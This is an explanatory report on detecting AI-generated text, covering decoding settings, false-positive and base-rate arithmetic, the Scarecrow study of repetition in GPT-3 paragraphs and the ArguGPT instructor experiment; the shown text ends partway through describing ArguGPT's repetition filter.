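# Detecting AI-generated text: how well people and software do it, and whether repetition still gives it away

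## What counts as detecting AI-generated text?

Detecting AI-generated text means working out whether a person or a language model wrote it. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one, as do its rivals Claude and Gemini. Teachers, editors and admissions officers often judge by reading the text themselves. Others paste it into a detector, software that makes the same judgment. Student essays cause the most trouble, because a wrong verdict can lead to an accusation of cheating.

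Many readers believe they can recognize machine text by its repetition and its recurring examples. Whether they are right is hard to settle because researchers have used the word "detection" for several different tasks and disagree about what a detector is meant to find. Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor (2022), in *Machine Generated Text*, count anything "produced, modified, or extended by a machine", which would seem to include a student's own essay after a chatbot has corrected the grammar. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, compare that definition with two others and conclude that the field has no consistent target. They argue that, in practice, the target is usually the text models produce in response to the most common and direct requests, which is only part of what models can write.

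### How a language model writes

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. The rules for picking are called the decoding settings.

Suppose the text so far is "She poured the", and the next word can only be "tea" (60% probability), "milk" (30%) or "gravel" (10%). One rule for choosing the word is to always take the most likely one, "tea". Another is to draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which gives "gravel" one time in ten.

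Temperature changes the probabilities before the draw. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature *t*, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/*t* and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the program squares the three probabilities, giving 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and rescales them, which raises the probability of "tea" from 60% to about 78%. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more equal.

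With top-p sampling, the program keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. If *p* is 0.8, "tea" alone is not enough at 60%, but "tea" and "milk" together reach 90%, so the program keeps those two and discards "gravel".

| Setting | tea | milk | gravel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no top-p limit | 60% | 30% | 10% |
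| Temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Temperature 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| Top-p 0.8 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Top-p 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

These settings strongly affect how much a model repeats itself, so any finding of repetition has to be read with the chosen settings in mind. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed top-p after comparing ways of generating text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. When they searched for the most probable continuation, the model fell into loops, in one case printing the name of a Mexican university over and over. When they drew from the full range of tokens, the output became incoherent. Another setting, the frequency penalty, lowers the chances of tokens that the text has already used.

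A developer can also bias a model's choice of tokens in a hidden pattern, called a watermark, that software can look for later. This needs the developer's cooperation, and Geng and Poibeau point out that editing can weaken the watermark. This report covers detection from the text alone.

### Different tasks, different chance levels

The simplest task is to judge one text at a time. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, showed each participant five passages and asked them to rate each one on a four-point scale, from definitely human-written to definitely machine-generated. They then counted each rating as either human or machine. Human and machine passages were equally likely, so random guessing would be right half the time. On text from GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, participants were right 49.9% of the time.

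They leaned toward "human", though, giving that answer about two thirds of the time on the GPT-3 task. An earlier study, *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), found the same bias. Its first group of raters cast over 70% of their "definitely" votes for "human", although half the texts were machine-generated. This bias does not change the chance level in a balanced set, since a person who answers "human" every time still scores 50%.

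If nine essays in ten are written by humans, a person who always answers "human" scores 90%. So 50% is a fair baseline for a single-text test only when the two kinds of text are equally common. It also helps if readers don't know the proportions, because then they can't adjust their answers to match. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), a reader who had not been told the ratio judged 120 introductions to research articles, half of them written by Claude, and got 108 right.

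Choosing the AI-generated text from a pair is easier than judging a single text, because the reader knows that exactly one of the two is artificial and only has to compare them. Guessing gives 50% on average, whatever the reader's bias, because they can't answer "human" to both. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, tested the same eight frequent users of ChatGPT on both formats. In English, they scored 90% on pairs and 81% on single answers. Difficulty may not explain the whole gap. Guo and colleagues describe their score as the proportion of ChatGPT answers that testers detected, and for single texts such a score would leave out human answers that testers wrongly called artificial. A teacher judging one essay has no matching human essay to compare it with, so results from pairs overstate how well readers would do in practice.

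Another task is to find where machine text begins. *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which a ten-sentence passage opens with human writing and may switch to a model's continuation at any point. Players saw one sentence at a time and stopped when they thought the switch had come. There were ten equally likely outcomes, including no switch, so chance is 10%. Players picked the exact sentence 23.4% of the time, which is more than twice the chance rate, though it looks low beside the other figures. In rounds with some machine text, they stopped somewhere inside it 72.3% of the time, so many of the wrong guesses were late but still landed on machine text.

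Some studies measure the problems readers find in a text without having them judge who wrote it. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021), Dou, Forbes and colleagues had crowd workers read paragraphs without knowing their source, highlight every problem they noticed, and label each one with an error type such as bad math or redundancy. The workers didn't guess authorship, so there is no accuracy score to compare with chance. The study instead measured how much of the human and machine text they marked with each error type, and they marked problems in human paragraphs too. A feature that is more common in machine text can be a clue to its origin, but only a separate experiment can show whether readers use that clue, or use it well.

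The most demanding task is to name the model that wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave AI models stories, news articles and op-eds by 34 models from 11 labs and asked which lab and model had written each one. The models got no list of candidates, so the test has no simple chance level, though blind guessing among 11 known labs would succeed about 9% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right lab for 60% of the texts and the exact model for 11%. It named the right lab for nearly 100% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

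Detecting AI-generated text is different from certifying that a particular student wrote an essay under the required conditions. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) separates certification from classifying a text as human-like or machine-like, and from attributing it to the process that produced it. Each task needs a different kind of evidence.

### How to count the mistakes

A detector, whether software or a human reader, can miss AI-generated text or flag human-written text, and a single score doesn't show which error it makes. The true positive rate is the share of AI-generated texts that the detector flags as AI. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags as AI. Accuracy is the share of all texts that it classifies correctly. To know how likely a flagged text is to be AI-generated, one also needs the base rate, which is the share of AI-generated texts among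 all the texts checked.

If 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-generated, the base rate is 10%. A detector with a true positive rate of 95% flags 95 of those 100. The proportion of flagged essays that are AI-generated then depends on how many of the 900 student-written essays it also flags.

| | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated essays flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Innocent essays flagged | 9 | 90 |
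| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 51% |
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 90.5% |

With the higher false positive rate, about half of the accusations are against innocent students. Accuracy barely reflects this problem, since it is still above 90%. A detector that flagged nothing would score 90% on the same texts.

Even an accurate detector's flags can be mostly wrong if the base rate, the share of texts that are AI-generated, is low. Schnell gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If half of all essays are AI-generated, 95% of its flags are right. If only 1% are, that falls to about 16%, because false alarms from the many human essays outnumber the correct flags.

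The base rate for student writing in 2026 is probably higher than 1%. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran a commercial detector over nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program in public policy. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants had submitted at least one essay that was probably written mainly by AI, which the program forbids. The rate was 69.3% among international applicants and 38.6% among domestic ones. Each applicant wrote several essays, so the share of essays may well be lower than the share of applicants. Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026) reported that Turnitin, whose software universities use to check for cheating, had found "at least some" evidence of AI writing in half of the student work it assessed. That is a looser standard than an essay written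 mainly by AI.

Both estimates come from detectors, which is a little circular. As a check, Isley and colleagues ran the same detector on essays from the three cycles before ChatGPT, and it flagged virtually none. A figure for one program or one company's customers does not carry over to a particular classroom. A teacher who sets a handwritten draft first, for example, may face a very different mix of human and AI text.

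Most detectors compute a score and flag text that scores above a threshold. Raising the threshold means that fewer human writers are falsely accused but more AI text gets through. Desai and colleagues consider a near-zero false positive rate essential for any serious detector because they think a false accusation does far more harm than a miss. A small test can't establish such a rate. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), human readers judged 30 human and 30 AI-generated articles per experiment. This design is sensible for comparing readers, but with only 30 human articles, a single mistake gives a reader a false positive rate of 3.3%.

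A score of "98% AI-generated" might be an estimate of how much of the text looks artificial, a ranking against a reference collection, or a raw model score expressed as a percentage. It should not be read as the probability that AI wrote the essay. As Schnell notes, calculating that probability would also require a base rate, the share of essays in the class that are AI-written, which the detector's makers cannot know for every class that uses it.

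### Who chose the words, and who had the ideas

Texts often have more than one author, although everything above assumes only one. In August 2026 the commercial detector Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated, and Druckenmiller replied that of course he had used AI. The newspaper's editorial page editor, Paul Gigot, defended the piece on the grounds that the argument was the author's own. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recounts the episode and observes that the detector's result and Gigot's defense concerned different questions, the first about the wording and the second about the ideas. Ideas here means what the author decided to say: the claims, the events and their order.

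Crossing the two gives four combinations, here with a student essay in each.

| | A person chose the words | A model chose the words |
|---|---|---|
| **A person had the ideas** | The student plans and writes the essay alone | The student gives a model a detailed outline, or a finished draft to polish |
| **A model had the ideas** | The student gets a plan from a model and writes the essay unaided | The student pastes in the question and submits the answer |

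Detectors based on wording and detectors based on ideas give very different results on the two mixed cases. Rajendhran and colleagues built IdeaLens, a detector that receives only an outline of each document. In training, they also paraphrased the outlines to remove the original phrasing. They then had 17 computer science graduate students and faculty write 50 stories, in person, from the outlines of AI-generated stories. Pangram, a wording-based detector, flagged 8% of the results as AI, and IdeaLens flagged 68%. In the reverse experiment, models wrote documents from full outlines of human work. Pangram flagged 92% of those and IdeaLens 7%.

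Neither detector failed. Pangram is right that a model wrote the sentences in the reverse experiment, and that should matter to a teacher who wants to know whether a student can write. If the teacher wants to know whether the student can think of an argument, the ideas should matter more, and the teacher may wrongly clear a student who wrote up a model's plan in their own words.

Definitions of AI text differ on human writing that a language model has lightly edited. Desai and colleagues count a human text as AI-worded once it has passed through a model, however little the model changed. The lightest edits in one of their collections changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only when the editing exceeds a certain amount. The same document can therefore count as AI text under one definition and human text under the other, so Desai and colleagues left Pangram's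 results on such documents out of their comparison.

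## What did Dou et al. (2022) find about repetition?

Dou and colleagues published their study of errors in machine text at a computational linguistics conference in May 2022. Clark and colleagues' near-chance result on GPT-3 text had helped prompt the study. Readers could mark ten kinds of problem, including repetition. The fullest account is in an earlier version of the paper, *SCARECROW* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021), named after their method.

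### How the study worked

Each test began with the opening sentence of a real news article. A language model then continued it for a paragraph, or Dou and colleagues used the article's own continuation. They ended each continuation at the first sentence break after 80 tokens, and if a model reached 145 tokens without one, they generated a new continuation. They counted whole words and punctuation marks as tokens, not the word pieces that models use. They took all the articles from January 2020 because GPT-3, which had trained on web pages from 2016 to 2019, might have copied from older articles, and because the pandemic began to take over the news in February.

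Dou et al. compared four models with human journalists. GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL differ in size, measured in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Grover has the same size and design as GPT-2 XL but was trained on news articles. GPT-3 is by far the largest. For the main comparison, every model used the same decoding settings, which make word choice quite random: a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.96 and no frequency penalty.

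| Writer | Parameters | Paragraphs | Marks per reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 81 | 4.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 81 | 3.8 |
| Grover | 1.5 billion | 80 | 3.8 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 206 | 3.0 |
| People | | 79 | 2.9 |

Another 781 paragraphs came from GPT-3 under 13 other combinations of settings, for a total of 1,308.

The readers were workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk. Each received $40 to complete a training course and had to score at least 90 out of 100 on its exercises. Those who passed earned $3.50 per paragraph. In pilot studies, individual workers missed many of the problems in a text, so Dou and colleagues had ten workers read each paragraph. This produced 13,056 readings and 41,862 marked passages, or spans.

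For each problem, a worker highlighted the smallest stretch of text that contained it, chose one of ten labels, rated its severity from 1 to 3 and wrote a short explanation. Workers knew that a person had written the opening sentence, but not whether a person or an AI model had written the rest. A demonstration of the marking tool on the study's website, *Scarecrow* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021), labels the continuation "Human or AI Model Written".

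| Group | Labels |
|---|---|
| Language errors | Grammar and Usage; Redundant; Off-Prompt (unrelated to the opening sentence, or contradicts it); Self-Contradiction; Incoherent |
| Factual errors | Bad Math; Commonsense (such as a spa that sews dresses); Encyclopedic (gets a known fact wrong) |
| Reader issues | Needs Google (a claim the reader would have to look up); Technical Jargon |

Human paragraphs drew almost as many marks per reading as GPT-3's, partly because workers also marked reader issues, which aren't really errors. They used both reader-issue labels most often on human text, since real news is full of names, dates and figures that a reader can't check from memory. Dou and colleagues left these labels out of their error totals, along with the mildest grammar errors, on which workers disagreed too much.

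### What counted as repetition

Dou and colleagues used the label "redundant" only for repetition, although in everyday English the word can describe anything unnecessary. The repetition could be of words, of meaning or, if excessive, of a topic. A worker who chose the label also had to highlight the earlier passage that the text repeated.

One of their examples repeats both a word and an idea: "Merchants worry about poor service or service that is bad". Another describes people who followed the tidying expert Marie Kondo's advice until they "created decluttered spaces and got rid of clutter and clutter-filled spaces". The second half of that phrase adds nothing to the first, although the grammar is fine and a spell-checker would not flag it.

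Longer loops are harder to classify. The demonstration paragraph on the *Scarecrow* website describes the search for a missing person named Luke. Police suspend the search at around 9 p.m. and resume it at 7 a.m., then do the same on the next two days, in almost identical sentences. Each sentence technically adds information because it gives a new time or day, but most readers would still call the paragraph repetitive. The label supports that judgment because it includes excessive topical repetition.

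Workers apparently found Redundant errors easy to explain. A typical note was "This was already stated" or simply "Duplication", while explaining a self-contradiction might take a sentence or two.

### Longer repetition, not more of it

How much a model seems to repeat itself depends on whether one counts the repetitions or the words they cover. Suppose a worker marks three repeated two-word phrases in a 100-word paragraph, and in another paragraph of the same length marks a single 30-word passage that restates the sentence before it. The first paragraph has more errors, but they make up only 6% of its words, while the single error in the second makes up 30%.

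Dou and colleagues mainly reported span coverage, the average share of a text's tokens that workers marked with a given error. By this measure, GPT-3's text was more repetitive than human text. It was also more repetitive than the GPT-2 models' text, which was surprising because GPT-3 made fewer errors of several other kinds, such as incoherence and common-sense mistakes.

When Dou et al. counted the marked passages instead, the increase disappeared. GPT-3 repeated itself about as often as the smaller models, or slightly less, but each repetition was longer. Weighting the errors by severity did not change the models' ranking, so the length of the passages explains why the two results differ.

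The models also repeated themselves in different ways. GPT-2 Small tended to repeat words, as in "dogs are starting to start". GPT-3 was more likely to circle a topic. In one passage, it wrote that readers should concentrate on the task at hand and not on their productivity, then that they should not think about how to be more productive, and then, "You should be thinking about how you can be productive right now." No sentence exactly copies another, and each shifts the emphasis a little, so it is hard to say where the repetition starts. Dou and colleagues describe GPT-3 as seeming stuck on a topic, rephrasing similar ideas more often than they would hope of a human writer.

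The smaller models' low repetition scores don't necessarily mean that they wrote with more variety. GPT-2 Small contradicted itself less than most of the other models, and Dou and colleagues suggest that this was because its text was too incoherent to make a point and then reverse it. Incoherence may also explain some of the difference in repetition between models, since a model has to make a recognizable point before it can repeat it.

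The amounts were also small. Forbes, one of the study's two lead authors, reports in the doctoral dissertation *From Physical to Social Commonsense* (2021) that GPT-3's Redundant coverage was 2% under the shared settings, or about two words in a 100-word paragraph. The gap between GPT-3 and human journalists on this measure therefore can't have been more than two percentage points, even if the journalists never repeated themselves.

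Repetition was more common on average in GPT-3's writing than in human writing, but someone judging a single paragraph usually wouldn't have noticed any. To check how stable their results were, Dou and colleagues drew repeated samples of 50 GPT-3 paragraphs, each sample with about 500 readings. On average, a sample contained about 115 Redundant marks, fewer than one for every four readings. So in at least three quarters of the readings, the worker marked no repetition.

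### How the settings changed the result

GPT-3 became much more repetitive when Dou and colleagues reduced the randomness in its choice of words. The table uses Forbes's figures for span coverage, all with a top-p of 0.96. "All errors" is the total for the eight types of error, without the reader issues.

| Rule for choosing tokens | Redundant, no penalty | Off-Prompt, no penalty | All errors, no penalty | All errors, with frequency penalty |
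|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most likely | 29% | 5.2% | 37% | 8.9% |
| Temperature 0.4 | 18% | 7.7% | 31% | 11% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 7.3% | 8.0% | 21% | 11% |
| Temperature 1 | 2.0% | 9.7% | 18% | 16% |

When GPT-3 always took the most likely token, 29% of its text was redundant, which was more than three quarters of its total error coverage. Holtzman and colleagues had seen GPT-2 fall into loops under a similar rule. At a temperature of 1, the repetition almost vanished, but nearly twice as much of the text was off the subject. With the temperature held at 1, lowering top-p from 0.96 to 0.4 had a similar effect to lowering the temperature, raising Redundant coverage from 2% to 13% and cutting Off-Prompt coverage from 9.7% to 5.8%.

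GPT-3's repetition score varied by 27 percentage points depending on the settings, while GPT-3 and people differed by at most two points under the shared settings. The claim that "GPT-3 repeats itself" could therefore describe more than a quarter of the text or almost none of it, and someone reading a finished text can't see which settings produced it.

The frequency penalty works directly on repeated tokens. Before the program turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, it lowers the score of every token that the model has already produced:

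new score = old score − (number of earlier uses × penalty)

Suppose the next word in the story about Luke could be "search", with a score of 5, or "hunt", with a score of 4. At a temperature of 1, the odds between two tokens are *e* (about 2.718) raised to the difference in their scores. The difference here is 1, so the odds are about 2.7 to 1 in favor of "search". Now suppose the model has already written "search" twice but not "hunt", and the penalty is 1 per use. The score for "search" falls to 5 − (2 × 1) = 3, while "hunt" stays at 4, so the odds become about 2.7 to 1 in favor of "hunt". After a third use of "search", they would be about 7.4 to 1.

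Dou and colleagues tried a penalty of 1 with seven combinations of temperature and top-p, and total error coverage fell in all seven. It fell sharply where GPT-3 had been most repetitive and slightly elsewhere. At a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.7, for instance, it fell only from 17% to 16%. The least random text had the most errors without the penalty but the fewest with it.

Forbes gives the span coverage of Redundant errors only for the paragraphs generated without a penalty. When GPT-3 always took the most likely token, these errors covered 29% without the penalty. With the penalty, all errors together covered 8.9%, so it must have cut the coverage of Redundant errors by at least two thirds.

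The formula only counts tokens, though, so it doesn't penalize repeating an idea in different words. Replacing "search" with "hunt" avoids the penalty, even if the sentence means the same as the last one. The penalty is probably good at breaking loops but much less good at stopping GPT-3 from returning to the same topic. Dou and colleagues suspected that the underlying problem was structure. They thought that a text that keeps paraphrasing an idea seems stuck, while one that moves on too fast without linking its ideas becomes incoherent, and that models had difficulty finding the balance.

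### The best GPT-3 text against real journalism

GPT-3 made the fewest apparent errors when it always took the most likely token and had the penalty switched on. Under those settings, workers found about as many errors in its paragraphs as in human ones, and the mix of error types was similar. The largest differences were that GPT-3 had more Redundant errors and the journalists had more errors of grammar and usage.

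Dou and colleagues doubted that GPT-3's text was as good as the human text, so one of them checked a sample of the marks by hand. The sample had ten marks for each of the eight error types from GPT-3's paragraphs and the same number from human paragraphs, 160 in all. Some marks on the human text were for stray links and advertisements that a program had copied from the web along with the article, and the checker set these aside as formatting faults. After adjusting for how common each error type was, Dou and colleagues estimated that 48% of the marks on GPT-3's text pointed to real errors, compared with 9% for human articles.

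With similar numbers of marks on each side, that would give GPT-3 about five times as many real errors as the journalists. The estimate is rough because there were only ten marks per type, so one changed verdict moves that type's score by ten percentage points, and because one of the study's own authors checked the marks by reading them carefully. The gap is wide enough that a better check would probably still show it, though the exact figures might change.

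Anyone who looks for signs of AI in student writing should worry about the 9% figure. These workers had trained for the task, had no student to suspect and received the same pay whatever they found, yet about nine in ten of the faults they reported in competent human prose were not there. The figure covers all eight error types together, so the rate for repetition alone could be higher or lower. But a teacher who already suspects a student will probably find repetition when rereading the essay for it, and is in a weaker position to judge it than those workers were.

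### How well people and software spot repetition

Ten workers read each paragraph, so Dou and colleagues could also measure how far the workers agreed about what was repetitive by comparing each one with the other nine. For Redundant errors, precision averaged 0.88, meaning that at least one other worker had also marked 88% of the words a worker marked as Redundant. Recall averaged 0.35, meaning that a worker marked 35% of the words that any of the others had marked as Redundant.

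Dou et al. also trained a program to find the errors, starting from an existing language model called RoBERTa and using the marks on 1,063 paragraphs. Measured against the combined marks of all ten workers, the program found 82% of the words marked as Redundant errors (a recall of 0.82), but only 23% of the words it flagged as Redundant had been marked that way by the workers (a precision of 0.23).

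| | One worker | The program |
|---|---|---|
| Words marked as redundant | about 40 | about 357 |
| Marked by the comparison group too | 35 | 82 |
| Marked by the comparison group but missed | 65 | 18 |

The worker marks little, and somebody else usually agrees with those marks. The program finds most of the repetition but also marks about 275 words that no worker objected to. The program was a first attempt, and Forbes notes that nobody had searched thoroughly for its best training settings.

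Workers were best at spotting repetition. Their recall for it was the highest of the ten labels, and their precision tied with Off-Prompt for the highest. For most of the other labels, a worker found less than a sixth of what the others had marked. This may help explain why people so readily think of repetition when they describe machine text, whether or not it was the most common flaw.

Repetition is a more informative clue when a reader finds it than when a reader doesn't. If a reader marks a passage as repetitive, a colleague would probably agree. But a reader's noticing no repetition is only weak evidence that there is none, because one person misses about two thirds of what nine others would find between them. That is a demanding standard, since it counts passages marked by any of the nine, including anyone with an unusually low tolerance for repetition.

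There are two reasons to be careful with the high precision. First, it pools paragraphs from all the decoding settings, and the least random settings produced far more than their share of the repetition. By a rough calculation from Forbes's figures, three of the seven settings produced three quarters of the redundant text in GPT-3's paragraphs without a penalty. Loops that cover a large part of a paragraph are hard to miss, so agreement on subtler repetition may well be lower. Second, Forbes reports that only 38% of the words that any worker marked as redundant were also marked by a second worker. This is hard to reconcile with a precision of 0.88 unless the two figures cover different paragraphs or average them differently.

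More importantly, neither score measures the ability to detect AI-generated text. If students repeated themselves as much as the model did, a reader could find every repeated idea in a stack of essays and still not know which essays the model wrote.

### From news paragraphs to student essays

Dou and colleagues trained their workers, who learned to apply the labels. But the study had no untrained group for comparison and didn't ask workers to judge authorship, so it can't show that training makes people better at recognizing machine text. Crothers and colleagues nevertheless cite it, in their survey of detection methods, as further evidence that specialized training helps human reviewers.

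The result could be stronger or weaker for student essays, which differ from the test material. The continuations in the study were 80 to 145 tokens long, shorter than many single paragraphs in an essay. A longer text gives a model more room to repeat an earlier point, but Dou and colleagues chose to leave texts of several paragraphs for later work. Many students have also learned to state a thesis in the introduction and restate it in the conclusion, which a worker following the study's definition might mark as Redundant. News reports have no such convention, so the human paragraphs in this study are a poor guide to how much repetition is normal in an honest essay.

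None of the models in the study (GPT-2, Grover and a version of GPT-3) had been trained as a chatbot. They continued whatever text they received, and sometimes misjudged what kind of text it was. When one article opened with a question about working outdoors, GPT-3 responded with a string of further questions about office life. A student who asks a chatbot for an essay is using a system with additional training in following instructions, and ChatGPT appeared six months after the conference paper. The study's figures describe earlier models, so they can't establish whether newer ones still repeat themselves.

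Workers used the Redundant label only for repetition within a single paragraph. They had no label for an argument or example that also appeared in someone else's text, and Dou and colleagues did not compare the paragraphs for shared content. Their data therefore can't show whether a model gives many students the same examples. Even so, ArguGPT, a 2023 study in which English instructors judged essays, cited Dou et al. to support what its participants had noticed.

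## Where does the claim about similar examples come from?

The claim comes from English instructors in China. For *ArguGPT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked 43 of them to pick out machine-written essays and describe what set those essays apart. The instructors mentioned "similar examples" and "repetitive expressions", and the paper states that these two features "corroborate the findings of Dou et al." That is roughly true of repetitive expressions, but Dou et al. had reported very little about similar examples.

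### How the test worked

Liu and colleagues collected 4,115 essays by people, mostly learners of English, and 4,038 by seven OpenAI models, ranging from GPT-2 XL to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2023. The essay questions came from Chinese university courses and two exams, TOEFL and GRE. A typical question asks whether the writer agrees with an opinion, such as that young people enjoy life more than older people do.

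The researchers also tried 20 wordings for the instruction that went with each question, and chose the one whose essays got the best marks from an automatic scoring system. It included the sentence "Use specific reasons and examples to support your answer." So the instructors' complaints about the examples in machine essays were partly about something the models had been told to provide.

The instructors read only TOEFL essays, ten in each of two rounds. In each round, learners had written five of the essays (one low-scoring, three middling and one high-scoring). The other five came from GPT-2 XL, text-babbage-001, text-curie-001, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, one essay each. Babbage and curie are smaller versions of GPT-3, and text-davinci-003 is a late full-size version. Before the instructors read the essays, Liu and colleagues deleted sentences that began "As an AI model" and tidied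 the spacing and capital letters in all the essays.

The instructors rated each essay on a six-point scale from definitely human to definitely machine, and Liu and colleagues counted the lower three points as "human". The written instructions did not give the proportion of machine essays. After the first ten essays, the instructors saw the correct answers, wrote down what they thought distinguished machine essays, and rated ten new essays. They earned a bonus for each correct answer. They read quickly, taking an average of 15 minutes for the first ten essays and 10 minutes for the second ten.

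"Instructors" is a slightly loose term, since 20 of the 43 were graduate students who had worked as teaching assistants. Only 11 of the 43 said they were familiar with GPT models.

### How well the instructors did

The 43 instructors made 860 ratings.

| Share of ratings that were correct | First round | Second round | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All essays | 61.6% | 67.7% | 64.7% |
| Human essays | 75.3% | 79.5% | 77.4% |
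| Machine essays | 47.9% | 55.8% | 51.9% |

The instructors could tell the two kinds of essay apart to some extent. They called 52% of the machine essays machine-written but only 23% of the human ones, whereas someone tossing a coin would call about half of each machine-written. Liu and colleagues describe the 52% as chance level, which understates how well the instructors did. The instructors also leaned toward answering "human", as Clark and colleagues' participants had.

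Even so, this detector is too inaccurate for a real classroom. It flags 52% of AI-generated essays and 23% of human-written ones, so if one essay in ten were AI-generated, about four in five of the students it flagged would be innocent.

The instructors gave 26 more correct answers out of 430 in the second round than in the first, a little over half an essay each. No comparison group did the second round without seeing the answers to the first, so some of the gain could come from practice or from learning that half the essays were artificial.

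Oddly, instructors were better at identifying essays from the better models. They correctly identified 37% of the GPT-2 XL essays, 47% of those from each of the two small GPT-3 models, 66% from text-davinci-003 and 63% from gpt-3.5-turbo. Each figure is based on 86 ratings, so the difference between the last two means little, but both are far higher than the figure for GPT-2 XL. Instructors also correctly identified 84% of the low-scoring human essays and 71% of the high-scoring ones.

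Liu and colleagues think the instructors expected a machine to write well. ChatGPT was the latest model at the time, and the instructors had spent years marking weak student essays, so they mistook GPT-2 XL's weak essays for students' work.

### Similar to what?

"Similar examples" could mean that the examples within one essay resemble each other, or that separate essays use the same examples. The paper's illustration points to the first meaning. It quotes a single essay by gpt-3.5-turbo that describes a trip to Japan, a group tour of Europe and a safari in Africa, under the headings firstly, secondly and thirdly. The instructor correctly identified the essay as machine-written and gave the reason "Examples provided are redundant." Instructors also remarked that machine essays list examples without organizing them coherently, which is again a complaint about a single text.

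They had little chance to notice the other kind of similarity, because each round contained only one essay per model. In some rounds all ten essays answered the same question, which should have made shared examples easier to spot. Accuracy was 64.7% in those rounds and 64.6% when the questions differed, so if the five models were reusing each other's examples, that did not make their essays easier to identify.

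The instructors' remarks are fairly weak evidence. Liu and colleagues report what participants "generally" thought, without counting how many mentioned examples or how often that clue led to a correct answer. They print only reasons given for correct choices, so readers can't tell how often instructors gave the same reasons when they mistook a student's essay for a machine's. Instructors also had to write their descriptions of machine essays after seeing the answers, and it is easier to find an essay's examples redundant when you know a machine wrote it.

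Liu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Human essays contain repetition too, they note, which may have confused the instructors, and even those who knew about the two features were not very confident. Spelling and grammar mistakes and personal experience were more useful clues, and these pointed to human writers. Instructors who relied on a fixed writing format or on digressions from the question became less accurate, because student essays often have both.

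Some of the instructors' other generalizations don't hold up well either. They wrote that machines never use personal experience as an example, yet the essay about Japan, Europe and Africa is told in the first person. They also wrote that machines seldom use "I". But in the part of their collection used to train detectors, Liu and colleagues found "I believe that" 2,056 times in 3,338 machine essays and 207 times in 3,415 human ones.

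That count does show models reusing a stock phrase far more than people did. But on the TOEFL questions, gpt-3.5-turbo had a more varied overall vocabulary than middling learners, though a less varied one than advanced learners. This was measured by the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words, so repeating words lowers the score. Several variants of the ratio gave the same result. Three of the five human essays in each round came from middling learners, so an instructor who treated repeated words as a sign of a machine could easily have mistaken a student's essay for ChatGPT's.

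### Does this corroborate Dou et al.?

The remark about repetitive expressions fits what Dou and colleagues had found with different readers, a different kind of text and a related model. In their study, GPT-3 tended to keep returning to a topic over longer stretches than human writers did. One of the repetitive essays in *ArguGPT*, by text-curie-001, returns three times to the phrase "a more personalized experience", which any of Dou and colleagues' workers would probably have marked.

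But Dou and colleagues compared the models with journalists, whose prose had presumably been edited for publication, while the instructors compared them with people taking a language exam. A model's text can be more repetitive than a journalist's and still less repetitive than that of a student with a small vocabulary.

The claim about similar examples has much less evidence behind it, since Dou and colleagues had no label for examples. A worker might have marked the second and third of three similar examples as Redundant, but the published figures don't separate that case from other repetition. The paragraphs they studied were also short, which left little room to develop three examples.

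*ArguGPT* cites Dou et al. for two other points. One is that laypeople find machine text hard to spot, which it says Dou et al. and two other papers have shown. Dou et al. never tested this, but their introduction cites Clark et al., who did, and that citation may be the source of the mistake.

Liu and colleagues also summarize Dou et al. as finding more grammatical errors in human text than in machine text. Under the settings Dou and colleagues used for their main comparison, however, the human paragraphs had fewer errors of grammar and usage than GPT-3's. Human text had more only in the comparison with GPT-3's best settings, where most of the errors marked in human text turned out not to be errors.

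The instructors hardly needed the citation on this point. One of the learners' essays contains "oppsite" and "transpotation" in a single sentence.

### The essays the instructors never saw

Before choosing essays for the test, Liu and colleagues threw out about half of what the models had written because the essays were too short, repeated themselves, or overlapped too much with another essay by the same model. Anyone using this study to judge how repetitive machine essays are needs to know how that filter worked.

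A program compared every pair of sentences in an essay and counted two sentences as similar if they shared at least 80% of their words. An essay was removed if at least 40% of its sentences were similar to another sentence in it. For example, "Travel teaches young people about other cultures" and "Travel teaches young people about other countries" share six of their seven words, or 86%, so they count as similar. An essay of 20 sentences would be removed if it had eight or more sentences like these.

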